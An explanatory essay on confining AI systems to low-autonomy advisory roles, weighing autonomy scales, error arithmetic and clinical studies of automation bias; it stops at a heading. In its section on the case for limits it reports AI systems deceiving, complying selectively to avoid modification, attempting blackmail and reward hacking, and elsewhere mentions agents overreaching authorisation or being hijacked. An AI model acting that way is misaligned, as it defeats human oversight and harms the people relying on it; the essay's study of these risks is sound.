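# Restricting AI to Low-Autonomy Roles as a Way of Controlling Risk

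## Low-autonomy roles and the argument for them

In a low-autonomy role, an artificial intelligence (AI) system informs, drafts or proposes, and a person makes or approves each consequential decision. Many organisations give AI such roles to control risk. They expect a responsible person to see and stop any mistake by the system before it hurts anyone.

The virtual urgent-care clinic of Cedars-Sinai, a hospital group in Los Angeles, works on this pattern. A patient opens a mobile app and enters a complaint. An AI model takes the patient's history in a structured interview, which averages 25 questions in five minutes, and an algorithm combines the answers with the patient's electronic health record. The app shows the patient some possible diagnoses and offers a video visit with a doctor. When the software's confidence is high enough, it also gives the doctor suggestions for a diagnosis, prescriptions,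 laboratory tests and referrals. The doctor talks to the patient and decides. Software that gives health workers alerts, risk scores or recommendations about a patient's care is called clinical decision support.

Suppose the software mistakes a kidney infection for a simple bladder infection and suggests too short a course of antibiotics. The suggestion does harm only if someone prescribes based on it. The doctor can first ask about fever and back pain, and is responsible for the prescription. The restriction exists so that a qualified person judges the software's suggestion before it becomes treatment.

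### Scales of autonomy

An autonomy level describes how far the designers have set a system up to act without a person's involvement. Engineers have graded autonomy since at least the 1970s. The most widely cited scale comes from Sheridan and Verplank's *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978), a review of how people control undersea vehicles and their mechanical arms from a distance. It has ten levels, which later writers usually take from a 2000 paper by Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens. In paraphrase:

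1. The computer offers no help, and the person decides and acts alone.
2. The computer offers a full set of options.
3. The computer narrows the options to a few.
4. The computer recommends one option.
5. The computer carries out its recommendation if the person approves.
6. The computer gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts.
7. The computer acts and afterwards always informs the person.
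8. The computer acts and informs the person only on request.
9. The computer acts and itself determines whether to inform the person.
10. The computer decides and acts without regard to the person.

Low-autonomy roles run from level 2 to level 5, where nothing happens unless the person acts. From level 6 on, the action goes ahead if the person does nothing. The clinic's software is at level 4 when it offers the doctor one diagnosis and at level 3 when it offers several. The same software, with the same error rate, would be at level 5 if the doctor could send the suggested prescription to a pharmacy with a single click.

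A single scale of autonomy does not show which part of the work the machine does. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens therefore split a task into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding, and acting. A system can be highly automated at one stage and barely automated at another. At the Cedars-Sinai clinic, the software acquires most of the information and does much of the analysis before the doctor appears. It then proposes a decision, but has no part in the action. The doctor makes the decision but starts from a history that the software took. If the software failed to ask a question it should have asked, nothing on the screen would show the omission.

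Both scales date from a time when automation mostly meant vehicles and control rooms. AI agents are software that plans and carries out multi-step tasks with tools such as a web browser. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) grades their autonomy by the role left to the user. It follows one agent through all five levels with the same request, from a user who wants help working out how generative AI has affected the American economy since ChatGPT came out in 2022.

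| User's role | What the agent does | What the user does |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Suggests search terms, summarises reports on request | Plans the work, chooses sources, drives each step |
| Collaborator | Drafts a plan and works on its share of the tasks | Edits the plan, keeps some tasks, can take over at any time |
| Consultant | Plans and carries out the work, asks for preferences | Comments, redirects or pauses, but may be unable to take over |
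| Approver | Works alone until it meets an obstacle | Supplies passwords, signs off on consequential actions |
| Observer | Does everything | Reads the activity log, can press an emergency off-switch |

The Cedars-Sinai doctor counts as an operator only if the doctor's visit is treated as a new start. Feng and colleagues define the user as whoever issues the initial request, and in this clinic that is the patient. They recommend the operator level for high-stakes work that requires expertise, because mistakes there have serious consequences and because the absence of a human decision-maker raises questions of accountability and legal liability.

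The definition of a low-autonomy role includes higher levels of this scale than it first seems to. An agent may work alone for hours and stop for approval before each consequential step. Its user is then an approver, but the role still fits the definition because a person approves every consequential decision. Feng and colleagues worry that approval at this level can become "meaningless rubber stamping", and that an agent may not reliably recognise which of its actions are consequential.

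Low autonomy also differs from narrowness, though the phrase "a narrow supporting role" combines the two. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) treats autonomy as one of four separate dimensions of an agent, along with efficacy (how much it can affect its surroundings), goal complexity and generality. A general chatbot that only answers questions has little autonomy but is very general, so its users can use it for purposes that nobody tested. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel want graded levels because a single standard for all agents would burden harmless systems and fail to fully cover dangerous ones.

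### Capability, permission, intended use and actual use

Discussions of a system's safety often fail to distinguish between what the system can do, what its operator permits it to do, what its maker intends it for, and what people do with it. These can all differ for the same system at the same time.

An employee may be able to do a job and still need a manager's signature before starting it. *Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026) applies this comparison to AI systems at the oil company ExxonMobil. Reviewers first grade what an agent is technically able to do, which sets an upper limit. They then choose how much it may do, on grounds such as the possible impact, who will be accountable, and whether anyone can undo its actions. Changes committed to a code repository can be undone, unlike control commands sent to a chemical process. If the risk is still unacceptable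 at the lowest level of autonomy, the developers have to redesign the application. The Cedars-Sinai software belongs at the second of the scale's five levels, where the agent produces recommendations and people carry out everything.

Feng and colleagues also separate capability from autonomy, from the designer's point of view. In their examples, a capable agent has low autonomy if it must consult its user before each action, while an agent whose only tool is a calculator has high autonomy if it runs in the background all day unsupervised.

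A permission can take the form of a stated boundary or an enforced one. A stated boundary is a limit expressed in words, such as a label, a policy or an instruction like "Do not issue prescriptions." An enforced boundary is a limit that the builders put into the system so that crossing it is impossible or blocked. For example, they might give the system no connection to the pharmacy.

Intended use is the purpose, users and setting for which a maker says a system is meant. European law uses the term "intended purpose" and attaches duties to it. Actual use is what people do with the system in service, and it can be hard to establish. Researchers compared the Cedars-Sinai software's recommendations with the doctors' final decisions in the summer of 2024. According to Cedars-Sinai, doctors had to scroll down to see the recommendations during that period, and the researchers could not say which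 doctors had looked. The software was intended to give doctors suggestions to read and weigh, but in any given visit the doctor may never have seen them.

Users may misunderstand their role when working with an agent. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, trace some of this confusion to the word "agent", which still has no agreed definition. OpenAI emphasises independent work on the user's behalf, while Anthropic emphasises a language model's control over its own process. Lassiter and Bent also cite a 2026 study by Shome and colleagues in which some participants misunderstood when they needed to take over from the agent. Such people will not reliably supervise an agent, even if an organisation assigns them that role.

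A restriction on autonomy is a fact about permission. Whether it protects anyone depends on actual use.

### The argument in six premises

The case for low-autonomy roles as a safety measure rests on six premises, each of which can fail in its own way.

1. Advice carries less risk than action. This fails if people carry out most advice unchanged, because bad advice then does about as much damage as bad action.
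2. The person who decides catches the system's errors. The quantity that matters is the catch rate, the share of errors that the responsible person notices and stops. It may be low because the person lacks time, knowledge or independent information, or because of automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's suggestion when other evidence should have led one to reject it.
3. The assigned role describes actual use. This fails if users repurpose the system for a task that nobody designed or tested it for. It also fails if they find a workaround, a way of getting the work done that bypasses a step the software was designed to require.
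4. The role stays as it was set. Role creep defeats this premise: the system's role widens little by little after deployment, and nobody makes a fresh decision that the wider role is safe.
5. The system keeps to its role. Overreach defeats this one, that is, an action by an agent that goes beyond what its user authorised. A program that can only display text on a doctor's screen can hardly overreach. An agent with a file system and a web browser can.
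6. The restriction costs less than the harm it prevents. This fails if people overrule good advice so often, or add so much delay, that a system with more freedom would have left everyone better off.

Not every deployment depends equally on all six. In the clinic, nearly everything depends on how often the doctor catches the tool's errors and whether the doctor uses the tool as intended. For an agent that works through a company's files, whether the system follows its instructions matters as much.

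Some simple arithmetic connects the catch rate with the cost of the restriction. Let *e* be the share of cases in which the system's advice is wrong, *c* the catch rate, and *r* the share of correct suggestions that the person replaces with a wrong decision. If the system acted alone, a share *e* of cases would go wrong. With a person deciding, the share is

*e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*r*.

The person reduces the number of errors only if *ec* is greater than (1 − *e*)*r*. If advice is wrong in 5% of cases and a doctor catches 80% of the errors, the doctor removes four errors in every hundred cases, but that gain disappears if he or she also wrongly changes about 4% of the correct suggestions. If the system improves until it is wrong in only 1% of cases, wrongly changing about 0.8% is enough to cancel the gain. A more accurate system is therefore harder for its overseer to improve on. This calculation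 treats all errors as equally bad, though, and a doctor who misses trivial mistakes but catches lethal ones may be worth having even if he or she increases the total number of errors.

Data from real clinics suggest that leaving the final decision to a doctor can lead to worse recommendations. epocrates' *AI excels in virtual urgent care decision support* (2025) summarises the Cedars-Sinai comparison, which covered 461 visits. The software's initial recommendation agreed with the doctor's final one in 56.8% of them. Raters judged the software's recommendations optimal in 77.1% of cases and the doctors' in 67.1%. They rated the software's recommendation higher in 20.8% of visits and the doctor's higher in about 11%. The comparison is not a clean test of human oversight, because the sample left out visits in which the software lacked confidence, and doctors were better at adapting to information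 that emerged during the consultation. Still, the figures are evidence against the assumption that a doctor who departs from the software is usually correcting it.

A second advisory system, AI Consult, has undergone a stricter trial. It uses a large language model to check clinicians' records at Penda Health, a network of primary-care facilities in Kenya, and raises a red alert when an entry looks wrong or harmful. An earlier study of 39,849 visits, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (2025), found that clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it.

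*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) then reported a randomised trial of the tool with 103 clinical officers and 9,691 patients. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients whose clinician had the tool and 2.0% of the other patients. After adjustment for the facility and the clinician, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher, so the trial did not establish a benefit. It also did not find that the tool caused any serious harm.

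The trial's review of 1,000 red alerts suggests one reason why better advice may not have clearly improved outcomes: the clinicians, who kept full control by design, left much sound advice unused. An expert panel rated about 92% of the tool's outputs as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, and about 4% as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The panel considered their choice justified in only 28.4%.

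### The case for limits

Some who favour limits on AI autonomy worry about more than honest mistakes. In *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous*, Adewumi, Alkhaled and colleagues (2025) start from what they call misaligned values: deception, selective compliance to avoid modification, attempted blackmail, and "reward hacking", in which a system scores well in training by unintended means. They borrow a three-level scale on which a system can pursue set objectives, adapt to a changing environment, or develop its own objectives. They accept the first two levels and oppose the third only when it lacks responsible human oversight. They decline to set a time limit on this opposition.

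Their appendix lists 15 pieces of evidence that vary in strength. They treat some false answers as more than ordinary errors because the system kept giving them when questioned, but a system can repeat a mistake without deceit. Where deception is real, it also weakens the remedy, because a person who relies on a system's account of its own work will have trouble noticing what that account leaves out.

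In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) make a broader case that would hold even for systems with no hidden aims. The four researchers, from the AI company Hugging Face, grade agents by how much the model controls what a program does. At the lowest level, the program only prints the model's output, which is roughly what the Cedars-Sinai software does for the doctor. At successively higher levels, the model chooses between paths in the program, selects which functions to run and with what inputs, and controls whether the program continues. At the top level, it writes and runs new code. They argue that risk to people grows along this scale, and that nobody should build systems that can write and run their own code beyond predefined constraints.

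They collected statements about agents from research, product marketing, industry surveys and news, sorted them under 14 values, and considered how more autonomy would affect each. Safety concerns them most. Steps that look harmless individually can combine to cause harm, and an agent that works through the same screens as a human user can delete files or spend money without triggering an alert. They see a sharp change in security at the highest level of autonomy. Up to the fourth level, developers control the code that an agent can reach and can, for example, block it from contacting third parties. At the highest level, an agent writes its own code and can cause security breaches that its developers did not foresee.

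One harm can also lead to others. An attacker who hijacks an agent and extracts confidential data can use the data to ruin the victim's finances or reputation and to pick further targets. Mitchell and colleagues grant that autonomy improves assistance, efficiency and relevance, but they conclude that semi-autonomous systems offer a better balance of risk and benefit, depending on the task and on how people are involved. They reason carefully about mechanisms but do not count incidents by autonomy level, so they have argued that risk rises with autonomy without measuring it.

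Mitchell and colleagues define the top level of autonomy by an ability, that of writing and running unconstrained code. Feng and colleagues instead define autonomy by how far the agent works without its user, and their example agent can execute code at every level, including the one where the user is an operator. An organisation persuaded by *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* would withhold the ability to write and run unconstrained code. One persuaded by *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* could keep the tool and require the agent to consult a person before each use. This is easier and keeps the agent useful, but it relies entirely on the person paying attention and the agent following the rule.

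Mitchell and colleagues report that some supporters of full autonomy hope it would help researchers understand human intelligence, and that strong AI could offset human error and irrationality. Others expect artificial general intelligence to be fully autonomous by nature and to help with problems such as hunger and climate change. Mitchell and colleagues reply that even such a system should remain under some human control. This mostly restates their position and does little to answer the point about human error, which is hard to dismiss given the figures from Los Angeles and Kenya.

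*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* cites a false alarm, which it dates to 1980, when computers wrongly reported more than 2,000 Soviet missiles heading for North America. Bomber crews rushed to their stations, and people averted disaster by comparing different warning systems and finding that the report was false. The computers already had an advisory role, since they raised the alarm and people decided how to respond. The episode therefore supports low-autonomy roles more directly than it supports a ban on agents that write code. But success depended on people having other warning systems to check against, and a doctor who relies on a patient history taken by software has less to check it against.

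Mitchell and colleagues also find that for seven of their 14 values, including accuracy, consistency and truthfulness, some risks come from the underlying model and are present at every level of autonomy. A program that only prints a model's output can still print a falsehood. They warn that people are more likely to wrongly trust a system that is usually right.

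## Whether advice carries less risk than action

Suppose two hospitals use the same prescribing software, which is wrong in one case out of twenty. At Hospital A, the software sends prescriptions straight to the pharmacy. At Hospital B, a doctor reviews each one first and signs or changes it. Hospital B seems safer because the doctor can catch an error before it reaches the patient, and correcting it before signing takes almost no effort. Zheng and colleagues see the same difference between neighbouring levels of their scale. An agent that only recommends "can indirectly degrade human decisions", while the failures of an agent one level higher become actions.

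The extra time is more valuable when an action is harder to undo. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026), which proposes a way to insure against AI agents' mistakes, rates how hard each kind of action is to undo, from 0 to 1. Reading or searching scores 0, changing a file under version control 0.10, sending an email 0.80 and permanent deletion 1.00. A pause for approval is therefore much more useful before an email is sent than before an edit that can easily be reversed.

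Much stays the same at Hospital B. The software is still wrong in one case out of twenty. An overdose that the doctor overlooks harms the patient as much as one the software sent by itself. Nothing limits how many prescriptions the software writes. And if it fails to warn about an allergy, the doctor has no warning to judge.

### A formula for harmful errors

The expected number of errors that get past the person is

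*N* × *e* × (1 − *c*),

where *N* is the number of uses and, as before, *e* is the error rate and *c* the catch rate. The formula leaves out correct advice that people wrongly change. To estimate total harm, one would also multiply by the average severity of an uncaught error. Lassiter and Bent likewise describe an agent's risk as the probability of a violation times its expected severity.

For example, if a system is used 10,000 times and errs in 5% of those uses, it makes 500 errors. If people catch 80% of them, 100 get through.

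Now suppose that a share *q* of uses falls outside the assigned role, with its own error rate *e*′ and catch rate *c*′. The expected number becomes

*N* × [(1 − *q*) × *e* × (1 − *c*) + *q* × *e*′ × (1 − *c*′)].

For example, staff might ask about doses for children when the software's makers tested it only on adults. Suppose such questions make up 10% of uses, the software gets 20% of them wrong, and staff catch only 20% of those errors because they know less about the subject.

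| | Uses | Errors | Caught | Get through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Within the role | 9,000 | 450 | 360 | 90 |
| Outside the role | 1,000 | 200 | 40 | 160 |
| Total | 10,000 | 650 | 400 | 250 |

The tenth of uses that fall outside the role cause 64% of the errors that get through. Improving review within the role enough to raise the catch rate from 80% to 90% would stop only 45 more errors, while ending the outside uses would stop 160. Staff also catch 400 errors in total, the same number as when everyone kept to the role, so a hospital that counted only the errors it caught would notice no change.

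Heavier use can cancel the gain from review. Without a reviewer, all 500 errors in the original 10,000 uses would get through. If a reviewer catches 80% of errors but reassures the hospital so much that it uses the software ten times as often, 1,000 errors get through, twice as many as before. A fivefold increase is enough to make the total harm as large as it was without review, although each patient is still safer. The reviewer may also catch a smaller share of errors when handling five times as many cases.

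Advisory software can easily reach such volumes. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, studied a program that estimates a patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. As of August 2025, 731 hospitals were using it. The program scores every patient in the emergency department or on the wards every 15 minutes, and the median patient at the University of Michigan received 93 scores.

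### Errors of omission

The sepsis program also shows that advice can fail by not being given, which leaves staff with nothing to reject. Wong and colleagues examined 227,091 hospital encounters at four American health systems. To compare the sites, they set the alert threshold at each so that the program would detect 60% of sepsis cases in advance, which meant that the other 40% raised no alert before the sepsis began. Lower thresholds would detect more cases but produce more false alarms, and even at the thresholds used, only 13% to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis. When there is no alert, detection depends on whether a doctor or nurse would have looked at the patient anyway.

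People may look less carefully when they expect software to warn them. In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (2017), Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues had 120 Australian medical students prescribe for nine fictional patients in a simulated hospital system. Each case included one drug that was dangerous for that patient. Students missed the danger in 49.1% of cases when they had no software checking for errors, and in 8.3% when a correct alert appeared. When the software failed to flag the dangerous drug and flagged a safe one instead, students missed the danger in 77.8% of cases. They knew the alerts were sometimes wrong, and they had a drug reference at hand.

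The false alert may have distracted some students from the real danger, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of a missing alert. But the students did much worse with faulty software than with none, so the software's failure made them miss some errors they would have caught by themselves.

Software with this flaw can still be worth having. The students made 320 mistakes of all kinds without software, 132 with correct software and 597 with faulty software. The three groups of cases were roughly equal in size, so the software would have to fail in about 40% of cases before it caused more mistakes than it prevented.

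### Hard cases

Even when an AI only provides a risk score, a hospital can use that score to decide which patients a doctor examines. Bernstein, Chung and colleagues (2026) simulated this in *A novel statistical framework for quantifying risks and benefits of AI automation*, using 114,229 past screening mammograms. An AI model called Mirai scored each one for the risk of cancer within a year, and in the simulation radiologists read only those above a cut-off. At the cut-off that best balanced missed cancers against false alarms, radiologists would skip 85,220 mammograms, about three-quarters of the total. Of these, 223 came from women with cancer, including 141 whose cancer radiologists had in fact caught.

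If the AI's score only changed the order in which radiologists read the images, a person would still see every one. Once low-scoring images go unread, no person decides each of those cases, so the AI no longer fits the definition of a low-autonomy role, even if the hospital calls it decision support.

Risk classifications can understate the risk of advice. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) sorts the actions of AI agents in banking into twelve classes and rates "recommend / route", which includes setting priorities, as fully reversible. That is true only if someone has a reason to revisit the decision. A bank can reopen a fraud alert that an agent sent to the bottom of the queue, but the money may be gone by then.

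The mammogram studies also show how much risk can vary within one role. *Retrospective evaluation of a CE-marked AI system, including 1,017,208 mammography screening examinations* tested a different AI system. If it had cleared the lowest-scoring 70% of examinations, it would have cleared 1.8% of the cancers that screening had detected. In the Mirai simulation, with a similar cut in workload, the share was about 20%. The two systems had the same role, but the software, the women and the screening programmes all differed.

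A summary of a patient's record is more clearly advisory. Kahl, Frieden and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, collected written comments from ten doctors on 147 AI summaries at UC San Diego Health. The doctors reported missing information 46 times and invented or erroneous information five times. One summary left out a patient's assessment for a kidney transplant, which was in the notes the software had summarised.

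A reader can check a doubtful statement against the notes, but finding an omission requires going through the notes, which is the work the summary is supposed to save. The San Diego doctors had a reason to look for omissions because they were testing the tool. A doctor in a hurry would probably notice fewer. The tool used a model from March 2023 that could take in only a few notes at once. Newer models have largely removed that limit, but omissions still occur. *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries*, an evaluation at a Dutch hospital, found that 6.8% of the AI summaries scored two points or less out of five for completeness, and half of those lacked the course of the patient's illness. However, *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* found that individual errors had, on average, a low potential for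 harm.

In an emergency, a person may have no time to check advice. *A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care* describes a hypothetical junior doctor in a busy emergency department who consults an AI system about a patient with chest pain, as her department's guideline requires. Heavy workloads and time pressure make automation bias more likely. The doctor formally makes the decision, but if she has no time to question the advice or reverse the treatment, the advice carries almost the same risk as an automatic action.

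An automatic system with well-chosen limits may be safer where nobody could react in time. Hsu and colleagues cite a program that approves or declines card payments within milliseconds, but only within preset rules. They argue that a system with a tested way of failing safely may be less dangerous than one that hands difficult cases to an inattentive person.

A highly autonomous action can carry less risk than one with little autonomy. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic used its model Claude to rate about 998,000 individual actions by AI agents for autonomy and risk, each on a scale from 1 to 10. Sending automatic meeting reminders averaged 7.6 for autonomy and 1.7 for risk, while retrieving and displaying patients' medical records on request averaged 3.2 for autonomy and 4.4 for risk. Only 0.8% of the actions appeared irreversible.

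These scores are rough. Autonomous cryptocurrency trading received a risk score of only 2.2, and Anthropic could not tell whether such trades were real or simulated. Ratings of single actions also miss harm that builds up over several steps, which is one of Mitchell and colleagues' main worries. Most importantly, people probably give agents the most freedom where mistakes matter least. This would hide any added risk from autonomy, so the figures do not show that giving an agent more freedom is harmless.

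### What an autonomy level predicts

An autonomy level shows whether a person has an opportunity to stop an error before it takes effect. If a hospital removes that opportunity and changes nothing else, more errors will usually take effect. This supports the claim, which Lassiter and Bent repeat, that harmful behaviour becomes more likely as agents gain autonomy. But the level is a poor basis for comparing different systems, because it does not show how often the person uses the opportunity, how often the system is wrong, how serious its errors are or how many people they reach.

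Some recent methods of rating agents cover more than autonomy. Hsu and colleagues record an agent's autonomy along with its setting, the actions it can take and the controls around it. Judging by actions alone, they consider an assistant that drafts a wire transfer for one-click approval to be riskier than a fully autonomous agent that can only read data. They add that access to sensitive data can make the read-only agent considerably riskier.

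*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026) scores agents on twelve dimensions, and a high score on any one puts the whole system in the top risk tier. An advisory tool scores low for its authority to act, but it is still in the top tier if it handles regulated data such as medical records. This rule prevents a set of low scores from hiding one serious danger. It also puts the harmless reminder agent in the top tier, because nobody oversees it as it works.

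### Comparison with unaided work

People also make mistakes without AI, and a count of the errors that get past a reviewer does not show how many there would have been if the person had worked alone. Let *h* be the share of cases that go wrong in unaided work. The change in the number of errors is then

*N* × [*e*(1 − *c*) − *h*],

and a negative result means that the system prevents errors. If unaided staff in the illustrative example get 3% of cases wrong, they make 300 errors in 10,000 cases. With the software in its assigned role, 100 get through, so it prevents 200.

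When a tenth of uses fall outside the role, 250 errors get through, 50 fewer than without the software. The software reduces errors within the role from 270 to 90 but increases errors outside it from 30 to 160. The hospital would do best to keep the software and stop the outside uses.

Whether using the software for more cases prevents or adds errors also depends on how often staff err without it. If the hospital uses the software in its proper role for ten times as many cases, and staff would otherwise have handled them alone, it prevents 2,000 errors instead of 200. But if unaided staff get only 0.5% of cases wrong, the software adds 50 errors at the original volume and 500 at ten times that.

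The result of the mammogram simulation depends considerably on the choice of comparison. Radiologists had missed 82 of the 223 cancers in the skipped images, so Bernstein and colleagues count 141 additional misses. Radiologists with fewer images to read might also find some cancers that they now overlook. If they found 30% of those, the net loss would fall to 121. At a stricter cut-off, which would spare radiologists 36% of their caseload, there would be no net loss under the same assumption. But the 30% is hypothetical, and Bernstein and colleagues say the true rate is unknown.

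An unaided baseline also shows how much error to attribute to bad advice. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026), 13 Spanish family doctors carried out 260 consultations with simulated patients. When the software's leading suggestion was wrong and the doctors could see it, they gave the same wrong diagnosis in 55.8% of cases, after statistical adjustment. When they could not see it, they still gave that diagnosis in 38.8%. The doctors would therefore have made most of these errors without the advice, and the difference between the two rates was not statistically significant.

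Overall, the doctors included the correct diagnosis among their three answers in 74.6% of cases with the software and 62.3% without it. The unaided doctors could not consult reference works, so the benefit over ordinary practice may be smaller. One of the three researchers works for the software's maker.

Clinicians sometimes credit such tools with catching their mistakes. Njeri, a clinical officer in Nairobi who uses AI Consult, the tool from the Kenyan trial, told Michigan Public (2026) that it helped her recognise a possible heart defect in an infant she would otherwise have sent home. A specialist confirmed the diagnosis. In the trial, Agweyu and colleagues found that clinicians with the tool had 74% higher odds of recording an appropriate diagnosis and 71% higher odds of recording an appropriate treatment plan. Treatment failures did not clearly fall, perhaps because many of the errors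 the tool prevented would not have affected a patient's recovery within two weeks.

*A Task-Driven Human-AI Collaboration* (Afroogh, Varshney and D'Cruz, 2025) discusses a meta-analysis of 106 experiments by Vaccaro and colleagues. People with AI usually did better than people alone, but on average they did worse than whichever of the two was better alone. Working together improved results where people were better than the AI, but where the AI was better, adding a person made results worse than the AI achieved alone. The paper recommends full automation for simple, low-risk tasks and human oversight for high-risk ones, even where the AI is better on average, because a person may catch a rare but disastrous error.

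## Whether the person who decides catches the errors

The second premise of the argument for low-autonomy roles is that the person in charge notices and stops the system's mistakes. Researchers have tested this thoroughly in medicine and found that catch rates vary widely. In one experiment, inexperienced radiologists resisted about a fifth of the wrong suggestions. In a study of automated heart tracings, clinicians corrected about three-quarters of the software's false diagnoses.

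Three mechanisms weaken human review. Automation bias leads people to accept wrong advice, because they put less effort into finding their own answer when they already have one. Alert fatigue leads people to dismiss correct warnings, because most of the earlier ones were false or unimportant. Loss of skill leaves people less able to judge advice, because they have stopped practising the task without help.

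In the earlier formulas, automation bias lowers the catch rate *c*, while alert fatigue raises *r*, the share of correct suggestions that people replace with a wrong decision. Loss of skill lowers *c* and also raises *h*, the error rate of people working alone, so software can seem more valuable the longer its users depend on it.

### Automation bias

Checking advice takes effort, and most checks of a good system find nothing wrong, so skipping them saves time as long as the system is right. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious-disease medicine, quotes Skitka and colleagues' explanation that people become less likely to look for other information, or to think hard about the information they have, when an automated cue is present.

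Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and give each a BI-RADS category, a standard grade for how suspicious an image looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested category. The radiologists believed the suggestions came from a new AI product, but the researchers had simulated them. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, reports the results by the radiologists' level of experience.

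| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| High | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Catch rates in real screening could be higher or lower than these. No patient depended on the readings, and 30% of the later suggestions were wrong, far more than in clinical use, where the lower error rate might make people less watchful. The experiment also compared wrong advice with right advice rather than with no advice, so it does not show how many of the 12 mammograms the radiologists would have misjudged alone.

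Experience helped more in a smaller study of brain scans, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*. Nine readers examined 20 scans with and without AI, which falsely marked aneurysms on some of them. Inexperienced readers rated 63.3% of the scans the AI had falsely marked as unremarkable when they worked without it, but only 23.3% when they used it. Very experienced readers rated 63.3% as unremarkable both times, though 30 readings per group are too few to rule out a modest effect on experts.

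Training people in the weaknesses of AI does not reliably prevent them from missing its errors. Qazi and colleagues recruited 44 doctors in Pakistan for a randomised trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025). All had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. For half the doctors, the researchers had planted serious errors in three of the six recommendations.

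Doctors offered error-free recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those offered flawed ones scored 73.3%. The adjusted difference was 14 percentage points across all six cases. If the whole difference came from the three cases with planted errors, scores on those cases were about 28 points lower. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, only about 70% of the participants consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on those who read the bad advice was probably larger. The trial had no untrained group for comparison, so the course may have helped somewhat.

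Part of this effect may have little to do with machines. In an experiment Sánchez describes, the same wrong advice harmed doctors' accuracy to a similar extent whether it was attributed to an AI system or to a human expert. A second opinion from a colleague would carry some of the same risk, although a colleague's mistakes do not repeat across hundreds of hospitals.

Advice can also change people's confidence without changing their decision. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* (2026) asked trainee radiologists why they had revised their readings after seeing AI output. When they kept their rating but changed their confidence, it was mainly because they trusted the AI more than their first judgment. A reader who becomes more confident for this reason may not have looked at the image again.

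The earlier figure of three-quarters comes from a study that *Black Box Warning* cites. Software had wrongly diagnosed atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, from patients' electrocardiograms. Clinicians accepted the error in a quarter of cases, and in 10% it led to unnecessary drug treatment. Clinicians can check the tracing, which may be why they caught a larger share of the errors than people did in most experiments.

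### What a catch rate depends on

A person can miss an error without being biased, because they don't know the right answer. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) gives enough detail to separate bias from lack of knowledge. In the study, 46 doctors working in dermatology answered 16 multiple-choice questions each. Each doctor answered alone, then saw an answer from an AI system called CORA with the sources it cited, and could revise. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

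The published counts can be rearranged by who was right at the start.

| First answers | Decisions | Doctor right in the end |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor right, software right | 473 | 467 |
| Doctor right, software wrong | 48 | 31 |
| Doctor wrong, software right | 171 | 110 |
| Doctor wrong, software wrong | 44 | 0 |
| Total | 736 | 608 |

The software gave wrong advice in 92 cases. In 48 of them the doctor had started with the right answer, and in 31 of those 48 (65%) the doctor kept it, which Chanda and colleagues reasonably take as evidence against blind deference. In the other 44 cases the doctor had been wrong too, and none of these ended with a correct answer. Doctors therefore caught 31 of the software's 92 errors, or 34%.

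The doctors corrected 31 of the software's errors, but they also ended with a wrong answer in 67 of the 644 cases where it was right. They therefore scored lower than the software would have scored alone, which was 87.5%. The doctors gained a great deal from the advice, but as a check on the software they made the results worse. These were examination questions, and a doctor seeing a patient would have more information.

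The cited sources were meant to help doctors check CORA's answers. When CORA gave a wrong answer to doctors who had been right, they kept the right answer in 23 of 25 cases where they judged that no source supported CORA's answer, but in only 8 of 23 where at least one source seemed to support it. The difference is large, though the groups are small. Relying on a citation chosen by the system is not an independent check of its advice, because the citation is part of that advice.

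Errors of omission, in which the AI fails to flag a problem, give the person even less to check. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study in which ten British breast-screening readers interpreted 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. Of the cancers that the AI missed, readers detected a median of 71% without the prompts and 39% with them. In the earlier prescribing experiment, students also did worse with faulty software than with none. Both experiments included an unusually high number of software failures.

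### Evidence that people improve on the advice

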